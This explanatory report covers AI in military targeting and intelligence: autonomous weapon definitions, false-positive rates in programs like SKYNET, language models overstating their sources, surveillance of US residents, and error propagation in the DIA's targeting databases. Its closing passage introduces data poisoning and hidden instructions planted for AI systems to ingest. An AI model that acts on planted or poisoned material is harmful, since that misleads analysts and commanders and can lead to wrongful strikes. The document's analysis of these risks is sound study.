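# AI in Intelligence Databases and Weapons, and the Risks of Delegating Decisions to It

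## What counts as an AI decision aid, an autonomous weapon and delegation?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite photographs, keep records of foreign armies current, propose targets and steer weapons. Sometimes the software informs a person who then decides whether to attack, and sometimes a person switches on a weapon that selects its own targets. Diplomats have argued about such weapons for more than a decade and turned to the advisory software only later. Both debates concern how much of a decision to use force people may delegate to a machine, and what is then left for them to judge.

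### From photograph to strike

In an invented example, US planners are preparing for a possible war with another country, and their commander wants to stop that country from firing ballistic missiles in the first days. Setting such an aim starts the targeting cycle, which many people call the kill chain. The cycle covers the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides it into six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessment.

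A satellite photographs a walled compound with long sheds and heavy trucks. Nobody has time to study every picture, so computer vision software, which finds and labels objects in images and video, processes it first. Engineers train the software on thousands of pictures in which people have already marked the trucks and launchers. Training adjusts the program until its labels match theirs. Building a program from examples instead of writing out its rules by hand is called machine learning. Given a new picture, the program draws a box around an object and gives it a label and a score, such as "missile transporter, 0.87". The score reflects how closely the pixels resemble the training pictures, not the probability that anyone keeps missiles in the sheds.

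An analyst now compares the flagged picture with intercepted calls and older reports. A large language model may help. Developers train this kind of AI system on huge quantities of text, largely by having it predict the next word, and it can then summarise, answer questions and write. It might summarise forty reports in a page. The summary will read just as smoothly if the reports do not support it, so a careful analyst checks it against at least some of them. The analyst in this case concludes that the compound is a missile depot and records it as one in the database.

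The entry becomes part of what the US military calls foundational military intelligence, the standing record of other countries' forces, bases and infrastructure used in military planning. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency kept this record in a system more than 20 years old and had begun work on a replacement that would automate much of the updating people did by hand. Some agencies contribute source material such as imagery, and others turn it into authoritative records that commands and military services use, often through other software. The old database connected to hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations tools. Once the compound is entered as a "missile depot", people who never saw the photograph read that label as an established fact.

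Planners choose from a target database, the authoritative record of sites that a military may strike, with their location and function. A program scores several hundred candidates against the commander's objective, and the depot ranks fourth. Specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate how many civilians the blast might harm. Software is moving into this phase too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions a US start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. An AI agent, which is a model with the tools and permissions to carry out a task over many steps, could go further. It could query the database, request another satellite pass, run the damage estimate and give an officer a finished proposal.

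The commander then approves the strike and assigns aircraft, crews plan and fly the mission, and analysts study new images to see whether the sheds are still standing. If a missile truck drives off before the aircraft arrive, the crews have no time for the full cycle and run a shorter one within the mission phase. In U.S. Department of Defense (2018) doctrine, the steps of this "dynamic targeting" are find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target and engage, followed by an assessment.

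### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Most of the software discussed in this report is decision-support software, which gathers data and recommends options while a person formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in war, describes these systems as tools that combine sources such as satellite imagery, phone signals or social media feeds into analyses, recommendations and predictions. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* lists them among the most widespread military uses of AI. Blanchard and Bruun add that some may only filter and flag information, while others forecast troop movements or nominate targets. They find uses for these tools throughout the targeting cycle, though their use in setting objectives is still more hoped for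 than practised. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are used only once the mission is under way.

The US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, sets its policy on autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them "without human intervention" after a person has activated them. Neither definition requires AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 directive omits the word "human", which stood before "operator" in the 2012 version. The change makes little difference, since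 the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The Pentagon and the ICRC differ over what it means to select a target. The Pentagon distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. If a pilot releases a missile at a formation and it homes in on one tank, the Pentagon still considers the pilot to have selected the target. The ICRC focuses on what the user does not know. In its account of an autonomous weapon, sensor readings that match a generalised "target profile", such as a vehicle's shape or heat signature, trigger the strike, and the user cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. That arguably describes the missile fired at the tank formation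 as well. The ICRC exempts weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already defined, so whether it would exempt this missile depends largely on whether a whole formation counts as a single target.

The boundaries of the American category are also unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one as members of the group the operator chose.

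The two texts also differ in scope. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Their purposes probably explain some of these differences. The Pentagon needs to sort its own weapons programmes for approval, and senior officials must review some of them, while the ICRC wants a treaty and looks first at what a weapon does to people. The American wording may change. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, though no new version seems to have become public by early December.

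### A mine, a gun, a drone and a ranking program

The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes landmines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons" because the victim or a vehicle triggers the strike, rather than the user. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon would also fit mines quite well, but its directive excludes them.

Many warships carry a gun that detects incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, fires without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. Both definitions cover it. The Pentagon calls it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" as long as a sailor can step in and stop the firing, and requires no senior review for such guns when they defend a crewed ship against missiles and other objects. A weapon's mode can matter more than its hardware. Blanchard and Bruun cite Patriot, a US air-defence missile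 system with a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area before it dives on a target. Some count as autonomous weapons and some don't. Israel's Harpy has been able to find and attack radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, which makes it autonomous under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. In earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, according to Just Security, an operator flew the drone and chose the target, and the guidance system took over for the final dive, even if the radio link failed. The Pentagon's definition makes those versions semi-autonomous, while the ICRC's excludes them from autonomous weapons because a person picked the target.

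The program that placed the depot fourth on the list is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, and the ICRC leaves decision-support systems out of its analysis of autonomous weapons. If engineers built the same ranking function into a missile launcher, the launcher could count as semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon includes prioritising targets among the tasks such a weapon may automate. A general could therefore fight an entire air campaign from machine-ranked lists without using an autonomous weapon.

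### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates the first arrangement with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second with its operator-supervised ones.

A person can move from one position to another during a mission. Suppose the planners send drones to destroy any missile truck within ten kilometres of the depot, and an officer watching the video can abort the attack. That officer is on the loop. If jamming then cuts the radio link and the drones carry on, the officer is out of the loop, even though nobody has changed the weapon or the orders.

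Militaries also restrict equipment that could act with more autonomy. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts that person in the loop. This restraint is partly a matter of procedure, which can change quickly. The ICRC warns that some weapons could become autonomous through a software update or a change in doctrine.

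Terms such as "human in the loop" identify who can veto a decision, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think. Lawyers and diplomats discuss those questions under the heading of "meaningful human control".

### Facts, advice and action

People can leave a machine to supply facts, recommend an action, or act. Computer vision that labels trucks supplies facts, the ranking program recommends, and the ship's gun acts. This division dates back to the start of computerised air defence. SAGE, a US network from the late 1950s, combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft and highlighted which defences were within range, and its operators then ordered the engagement. Later, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the network could send updates directly to the units that fired. In practice the kinds of delegation overlap, since a screen with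 one recommended option and a ten-second countdown leaves little for the person to do.

Leaving a machine to act is, in one respect, the most dangerous of these. Blanchard and Bruun observe that when an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. That extra step protects people when the person using the system has some way to check its output.

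Suppose instead that the army left the depot three years ago and a food wholesaler moved in, so the trucks in the photograph deliver rice. The software labels them missile transporters. The analyst agrees, because an old report mentions missiles at the site. Months later the commander asks sensible questions: whether the strike serves the objective, whether the bomb is the right size, and how close the nearest houses are. A lawyer correctly confirms that a missile depot is a lawful target. The commander and the lawyer make real decisions, but both assume the label is right. Only the analyst considered whether the building was a missile depot, and the analyst had already seen the software's label.

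The ICRC describes two ways this gets worse. Where several systems feed one planning process, an error in the first can spread through the rest. Users are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, and someone who launches an attack on that output alone is a "rubber stamp". But even if the commander in the depot case diligently reads the whole file, he or she will still get it wrong if everything in it comes from the same label. Omissions are even harder to catch than doubtful labels, because the reviewer never sees the missing evidence, such as a photograph of shoppers at the gate that the sorting software ranked too low for anyone to open.

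Such mistakes don't require AI, since clerks could misfile a building before computers existed. The ICRC accepts that careful use of these systems can give commanders more information and spare civilians, for example by recognising protective emblems or alerting troops to people nearby. Software of that kind might have caught the mistake about the wholesaler. Someone who had not seen the label and had the authority to call the aircraft back might also have caught it by checking the compound again shortly before the strike.

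## What does AI do for intelligence analysts, and how often is it wrong?

The mistake about the depot began when an analyst accepted a label that software had assigned. In *ai and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they rely on an intelligence service to watch for them and to do much of the interpretation. The service now passes some of that work to software.

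Analysts use AI largely because they have too much material to review. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, is expanding its fleet. Its principal deputy director, William Adkins, told a 2026 conference that the agency was looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" and lacked the people to go through it all, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

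### From intercepted calls to drafted reports

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, collects more speech and text than its linguists can get through. Software sorts the material first, typically by turning speech into text, comparing the voice with recordings of known speakers, and ranking the results so that people start with the most promising. According to a June 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, the NSA's Human Language Technology program identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages. Analysts can then triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction.

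Translation was also among the uses the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried out in some 300 AI projects in 2025, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Translation mistakes are hard to see. For example, "The wedding is on Friday" may be code for an attack or just an invitation. A linguist who knows the speaker's dialect and family might be able to tell which, but an analyst who reads only the English may not realise that the sentence is ambiguous.

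The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the main American user of AI for photographs and video. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes computer vision software, partly inherited from the Pentagon's Project Maven, that has generated millions of labels. MeriTalk (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said in May 2025 that it was using AI to sift millions of detections a day. The agency has also invited companies to submit their vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the NGA labels AI-made products with a standard notice that no human hands have touched them. The notice is useful, but a commander would also want to know how often such products are wrong.

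Another task is working out which records concern the same person. Older programs look for shared identifiers, such as a name or telephone number. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used one called FALCON-SA, made by Palantir, to link government and commercial databases and find connections nobody had noticed, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Such software may treat one man with two phones as two people, or merge the records of two men called Muhammad Khan, so that an innocent man's file includes the other's history.

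Software that spots unusual patterns learns what ordinary network traffic or shipping in a strait looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it doesn't need a list of suspects. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief wants AI to find anomalies faster and expects it to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks. Most anomalies have innocent explanations. For example, a ship may be loitering because its engine has failed.

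Language models have brought AI into analysts' reading and writing. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises public sources and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also said the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says nobody was involved in writing it. Neither article gives the report's subject or says whether anyone checked it before it went out.

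Less is publicly known about other countries. Semafor mentions that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote in a 2021 paper on AI ethics that its ambitions for AI included mapping the networks behind human trafficking.

AI agents could in principle search, translate and draft as one job, but agencies mostly describe this in public as a future development. Classified work may be further along. Ellis expected CIA officers to manage teams of agents "within a decade". The NSA has issued security advice on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting a model to outside tools and data (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). It is also reorganising into five "mission centers", one of them for AI, which should be fully working by January 2027 (Matishak, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*,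 2026). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" what models produce. In the remark that ExecutiveGov quotes, the purpose of checking is to comply with the law, though a lawful output can still be wrong.

### Why most flags for rare targets are false

None of these statements gives an error rate. But even a good program that searches for something very rare will usually produce far more false alarms than correct matches, because there are so few real cases to find.

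Take a program that searches a whole population for members of an armed group. Its detection rate, *s*, is the share of real members that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless people that it flags by mistake. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the population who really are members. Then:

share of flags that are correct = *s·p* / (*s·p* + *f·*(1 − *p*))

The top of the fraction is the members the program flags, and the bottom is everyone it flags.

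For example, if 2,000 of the country's 50 million people are members, *p* is 0.004%. If the program flags half of the members (*s* = 50%) and one in a thousand harmless people (*f* = 0.1%), it correctly flags 1,000 people and wrongly flags about 50,000 of the other 49,998,000. About 2% of the roughly 51,000 flags are therefore correct.

This program is 99.9% accurate, since it classifies all but about 51,000 of the 50 million people correctly. The odds are still about fifty to one against a flagged person being a member, but an officer who heard the accuracy figure might assume that the person almost certainly was one.

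The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on where people use the software. At a missile base where one vehicle in three is a launcher, a program with the same detection and false-positive rates would be right in 99.6% of its flags. Good results on a test set full of launchers are therefore weak evidence of how well the program will do across a whole country, where almost no trucks are launchers.

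Engineers can make the program stricter, which cuts false alarms but makes it miss more members. They can also add a second check. Suppose analysts review all 51,000 files, keep 90% of the real members and wrongly keep 5% of the others. That leaves 900 members and 2,500 harmless people, so just over a quarter of the names are now correct. This calculation assumes the analysts have their own evidence. If they mostly go by the program's score, they will repeat its mistakes. They also have a reason to keep names on the list, because, as Just Security points out, an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a wrong one.

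### SKYNET

The best-known real example is an NSA program called SKYNET. In May 2015, The Intercept published slides about it that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The main presentation dates from 2012. The program searched the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. It used metadata, which shows who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Machine learning picked out phones whose users travelled and made calls the way known couriers did.

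The slides gave false-positive rates of 0.18% for one version and 0.008% for an improved one, and each version missed half of the couriers. Across 55 million phones, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false flags. Even at the better rate, only one flag in five would be correct in the above example of 50 million people.

One slide named Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the highest-scoring person who travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and travelled to meet militants for work, and a reporter who does that will have phone records much like a courier's.

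In February 2016 Ars Technica published *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup. In it the statistician Patrick Ball objected that the NSA had only seven known couriers, far too few to train and test the program properly. Martin Robbins answered in The Guardian that the NSA's slides did not connect a high score with a drone strike. On his reading, the NSA wanted leads to couriers it could follow to al-Qaeda's leaders, and analysts could drop a lead that went nowhere.

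Robbins was right that the slides don't support the headline. But the worry had some basis. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and CIA, had said that "we kill people based on metadata", which Just Security reads as apparently alluding to certain US drone strikes. The harm from false positives depends on what happens to the people flagged. Investigating 4,400 wrongly flagged people would take a lot of work, but if everyone on the list were killed, those 4,400 people would die by mistake.

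### What overloaded analysts miss

SKYNET's results are a reason not to use it to choose targets, but they also show how AI can help analysts search. In the example of 50 million people, a person picked at random has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being a member, while a flagged person has a chance of about 1 in 51, which makes the search nearly 500 times more efficient. Without the program, investigators would have to rely on informants and luck, and might never find most of the 1,000 members it flagged. A false negative can also be deadly if the person missed was planning a bombing.

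There is some evidence that AI helps people get through more material. NGA analysts reviewed 40% more imagery in a year with help from computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. Software can also combine signs that no single analyst would see side by side. An essay in Just Security suggests combining ordinary satellite photographs, radar images and intercepted signals to get a picture of a military installation that none could give alone.

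Some officials think waiting to adopt AI is the bigger risk. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach because "it doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that US agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

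The 40% measures how much imagery people got through, not how much of it they got right, so I would not read too much into it. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the NGA has to be correct when it warns of an attack or identifies a target. A useful test would compare analysts working alone, the software alone, and the two together on the same pictures, for which the right answers are already known. Agencies may well have run such tests, but the public figures are mostly about speed and volume.

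### Summaries that read better than their sources

US intelligence analysts can judge a language model's work against written standards. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, set these out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as *Analytic Standards* (2015). Belfer Center (2024) traces them to reforms that drew on official inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the mistaken intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Among other things, the standards require analysts to describe how good their sources are, state their own uncertainty, and separate what a source reported from what they infer. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words, so "likely" means roughly 55 to 80%.

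Language models sometimes invent facts, and they can break these rules without leaving any sign in the text. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers that popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. These were consumer products searching the open web. Newer models may do better, as might an agency's own tool working from a fixed set of reports, though those reports would be more fragmentary and sometimes deliberately deceptive.

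Models also tend to sound surer than they should. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their own answers were correct by 20 to 60%. Summaries can also leave out the original's doubts, which is harder to notice. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries and found that those written by models were nearly five times as likely as human ones to draw conclusions broader than the original supported. In intelligence work, a model could shorten "one source of unknown reliability claims that missiles may have arrived" to "missiles have arrived". Every word of that summary comes from the report, but an analyst who reads only the summary won't know that the claim rests on one source of unknown reliability, or that the source said only that missiles may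 have arrived.

Sourcing is the hardest of these problems to fix. A companion directive, ICD 206, requires finished reports to include enough information for a reader to find and check the sources. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues that language models can hardly comply, because they produce text from statistical patterns across their training data and may answer the same question differently the next time. This objection is strong against a model that answers from its training data alone, but weaker against retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant documents and the model then writes from them and cites them. Someone still has to open each cited report and check whether it supports the sentence, and the assistants in the broadcasters' study made errors even though they could search for sources.

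US intelligence agencies have tried to write rules for using AI. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive known as ICD 505, holds staff accountable for analysis they base on AI and requires that they be able to challenge or reject its recommendations. Recipients should get a notice, such as a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The link between inputs and outputs must stay traceable "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives agencies considerable discretion. The directive takes its minimum risk rules from a 2024 White House memorandum that the Trump administration rescinded in June 2026, so it is doubtful whether those rules still apply. Federal News Network reports that there are also detailed instructions for citing AI-generated material. Even so, Ellis was still asking in 2026 how analysts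 should source and validate AI-assisted work, and how much confidence they should place in it.

AI may eventually improve the record of analysts' reasoning. Finished reports have always left out most of it, including the explanations an analyst considered and dropped. A commentary in The Cipher Brief proposes that analysts use AI to keep a searchable log of all of it that others could audit. That seems a good idea to me, provided the log records what the analyst did and is not a tidy account the model writes afterwards.

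Predictions about people have the further problem that nobody may ever find out whether they were right. Engineers can check whether an object labelled a missile launcher is one, but Just Security notes that they have nothing to check a prediction against when the threat never materialised. If a model flags someone as a likely attacker and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have stopped the person.

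### Searching records about a country's own residents

These errors are more worrying when the records concern people in the United States. US agencies can buy a lot of data about them from commercial brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received smartphone location data, including from phones in the United States, and several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. In *Carpenter* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. The agencies maintain that these rulings apply when they compel a company to produce data, not when they buy it.

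Agencies bought and merged data long before language models existed, but someone had to organise the records, and searches usually had to start from a name or number. Language models can read unsorted messages, transcripts and reports directly. They can sometimes identify the author of an anonymous text from its content and style. In research that Just Security describes, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews after researchers had removed identifying details.

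An analyst can also start with a trait, such as a political opinion or a plan to attack a power station, and search for people who have it. For example, someone could ask which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against immigration raids, and get a list. Because only a few people in a large population plan attacks, the base-rate problem applies just as strongly here. A wrongly flagged resident may face extra questioning at the border or be put on a watchlist, which is almost impossible to challenge.

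Foreign intelligence collection also brings in residents' data. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA targets foreigners abroad, nearly 350,000 of them in 2025, and also collects their communications with Americans. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but collection continued under earlier court approvals. Several of the rules that protect those Americans were written for human searchers. When an analyst types an American's name or email address into the database, special restrictions apply and the system records the search. A model that looks for everyone organising a protest can find the same American without anyone typing a name. Reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must file a request, but a model that has read enough of the surrounding reports may work out who USP1 is without one.

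The third protection requires agencies to delete most unreviewed data on Americans after five years unless an official finds in writing that it has intelligence value. Staff time used to limit how many of these findings an agency could write. A model can draft thousands of them, and an official who has to sign them all will not read each one carefully.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that the law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans, which is one reason for the department's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms. Much depends on what counts as surveillance, since the Pentagon says its bulk purchases of data don't. In an earlier case of abuse, during the Vietnam War, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, many of them involved in protest or civil rights groups. Britain, by contrast, has a statute on its intelligence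 agencies' "bulk personal datasets", but Parliament relaxed it in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy.

Some of this can be fixed. An agency could have its system record every file on an American that a model opens, as well as the names analysts type, and apply the same restrictions to both. In Just Security, a writer from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance law, calls on Congress to make agencies show that their rules on searching, masking and deletion still work when a model reads the files.

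## What can go wrong when AI runs a critical database?

The record that lists the compound as a missile depot would be in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), an old system that is updated by hand. If nobody updates the record after the army moves out, the planning and targeting tools that draw on MIDB will keep showing the compound as a depot. Since 2018, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has been building a more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). With MARS, old mistakes could be corrected sooner, but the system could also add new ones to records that most users cannot check.

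### From MIDB to MARS

In SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*, Kathy Bukolt, who leads the MARS programme office, compared using MIDB to looking at a spreadsheet. An analyst researching a site had to know which other databases might mention it and search each one. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that MIDB also lacked information on space and cyberspace, ran short of storage, and gave only a static picture of each army's "order of battle", meaning its units, command structure, strength and equipment.

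MARS is meant to load incoming data automatically, track forces as they move, and take in public sources that MIDB leaves out. The plan also includes tools that detect anomalies, such as unusual activity at a base. Targeting software would link to all of it.

Many of the risks GAO listed in 2020 were typical of large software projects. Hundreds of other systems would have to connect to MARS, and the Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of it would cost $155 million. Units in the field might not have enough bandwidth to use it. Analysts might stick with MIDB if MARS differed too much from it.

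Two of the risks concern the accuracy of the records. Only certain organisations may change MIDB's records on a given subject, but the DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records in MARS. It was unclear how anybody would check all those entries in time. GAO's auditors also doubted that the DIA could validate its algorithms in a way analysts would understand, because the technology was immature. AI has improved enormously since then, but better AI does not resolve the question of who checks new entries. GAO's only formal recommendation was about consulting users, and GAO closed it after the DIA issued a plan in June 2021.

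MARS, the replacement for MIDB, is late. In October 2024 the DIA expected it to be fully operational in 2026, about a year behind plan, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late*. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gave a forecast of early 2026, when the agency would retire MIDB. Analysts can already use parts of MARS. But official targeting data still depended on MIDB in July 2026, and the transition was years behind schedule, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting.

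Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, said his team was linking "certain legacy datasets" to AI tools through the Model Context Protocol, but he did not name the datasets (SIGNAL Media, *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*, 2026). The agency plans to pair agents with legacy data before it moves on to specific missions (Edwards, *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, 2026). Kinney hopes to build agents within about a year. He imagines an agent that manages intelligence collection exchanging messages with others that handle strikes, logistics and planning (DefenseScoop, *DIA's artificial intelligence chief envisions 'agent-to-agents' interactions that support military operations*, 2026).

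### Reading a record

An AI system may have permission only to read a database, or also to flag doubtful records, write new ones, delete them, or grant access to other people and programs. The same error does more damage when the system has more authority. If a model misreads a depot's record while answering a question, the next analyst can still check the original, but if the model has written its misreading into the record, that analyst will be working from the error.

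Even a model that can only read the database may turn an old record into a confident answer. A planner might ask what is in a compound and get the answer, "The site is a missile depot." If the record was last reviewed in 2019, the answer will omit that date unless the designers made the software include it. Someone reading the record directly might have noticed the date. If three other systems copied their labels from MIDB, the model may also present them as three sources that agree.

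AI could also wrongly merge the records of two different people or places. The DIA plans to use record-matching software, known as entity resolution, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Defense Intelligence Agency is fast-tracking data and AI modernization*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT. Suppose the software confuses two compounds called Al-Salam, one belonging to the army and the other to a food company. If it can only read the database, the error affects only the answer it gives, and the original records are unchanged. If it saves a merged record and discards the originals, somebody has to work out which of forty old reports described which compound.

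### Flagging old records

Software that flags old records can do a lot of good, as a hypothetical database of 100,000 sites illustrates. Analysts review each site every seven years, and 1% of sites change use each year. The average record is three and a half years old, so the chance that its site has changed since the last review is 1 − 0.99^3.5, or about 3.46%. About 3,460 records are therefore wrong at any time (about 3,440 when averaged over records of every age). Even this slow cycle requires about 14,300 reviews a year.

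Now the agency adds a detector that compares every record with recent satellite images. It catches 3,114 of the 3,460 changed sites (90%) and misses 346. It also wrongly flags about 1,930 of the 96,540 unchanged sites (2%). Of the roughly 5,040 alerts, 62% are correct. How the alerts affect the database depends on who acts on them.

| What happens to the alerts | Old errors left | New errors added | Records wrong |
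|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No detector | 3,460 | 0 | 3,460 |
| A reviewer judges every alert correctly | 346 | 0 | 346 |
| A reviewer judges 95% of alerts correctly | 502 | 97 | 599 |
| The system writes every alert in directly | 346 | 1,930 | 2,276 |

With a reviewer, the agency removes most of its errors using about a third of the reviewing it normally does in a year. Even letting the software write directly to the database leaves fewer wrong records than doing nothing. This result is optimistic, though, because it assumes that the software always enters the correct new use. A detector may pick up changes in the trucks and fences but be unable to tell a food warehouse from a clinic.

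Direct writing also does worse in a well-maintained database. If *w* is the share of records that are already wrong, the software repairs 0.9*w* and spoils 0.02(1 − *w*), so it does more harm than good when *w* is below about 2.2%. With yearly reviews, for example, only about 500 of the 100,000 records would be wrong, and direct writing would raise that to about 2,040. Running the detector every month wouldn't solve this. If it makes fresh mistakes each time, the number of wrong records settles at around 2,200 or 2,300, because every pass damages good records while it repairs bad ones.

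The new errors are also harder to spot. An analyst has reason to doubt a label from 2019, but a label that software wrote this morning looks current. The total number of errors also doesn't distinguish between mistakes with very different consequences. Labeling a working depot as a warehouse may spare a military target, but the reverse mistake may get the people inside a warehouse killed.

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that before the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, senior US commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date.

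### Writing new records

People who write to a database can also spread one error widely. Bukolt told SIGNAL Media that analysts comparing two facilities in MARS had noticed an inconsistency and traced it to a faulty source. The error had spread to hundreds of records, which the analysts corrected 21 hours faster with MARS than they could have in MIDB. Bukolt could not say how the faulty information got into MIDB or how long it had been there.

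The analysts could make that correction because they could find which records relied on the source. This depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and who changed it. A model that condenses six reports into one entry can erase that record. If one of the reports later turns out to be a forgery, nobody can tell which part of the entry to remove.

Without provenance, a model's output can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Suppose an informant of doubtful reliability claims that the compound holds missiles. A model summarises the report as "missile storage site" and saves that phrase in the database. Another model uses it in a briefing on the province. A month later, an analyst asks how strong the evidence is, and the software finds the informant's report, the database entry and the briefing. These look like three sources, but they all come from one informant.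 Human analysts have made this mistake for as long as agencies have copied one another's reports, but software can repeat it thousands of times overnight.

### False data and hidden instructions

An adversary can plant false or manipulated material where an AI system will learn from it or look it up. This is called data poisoning.

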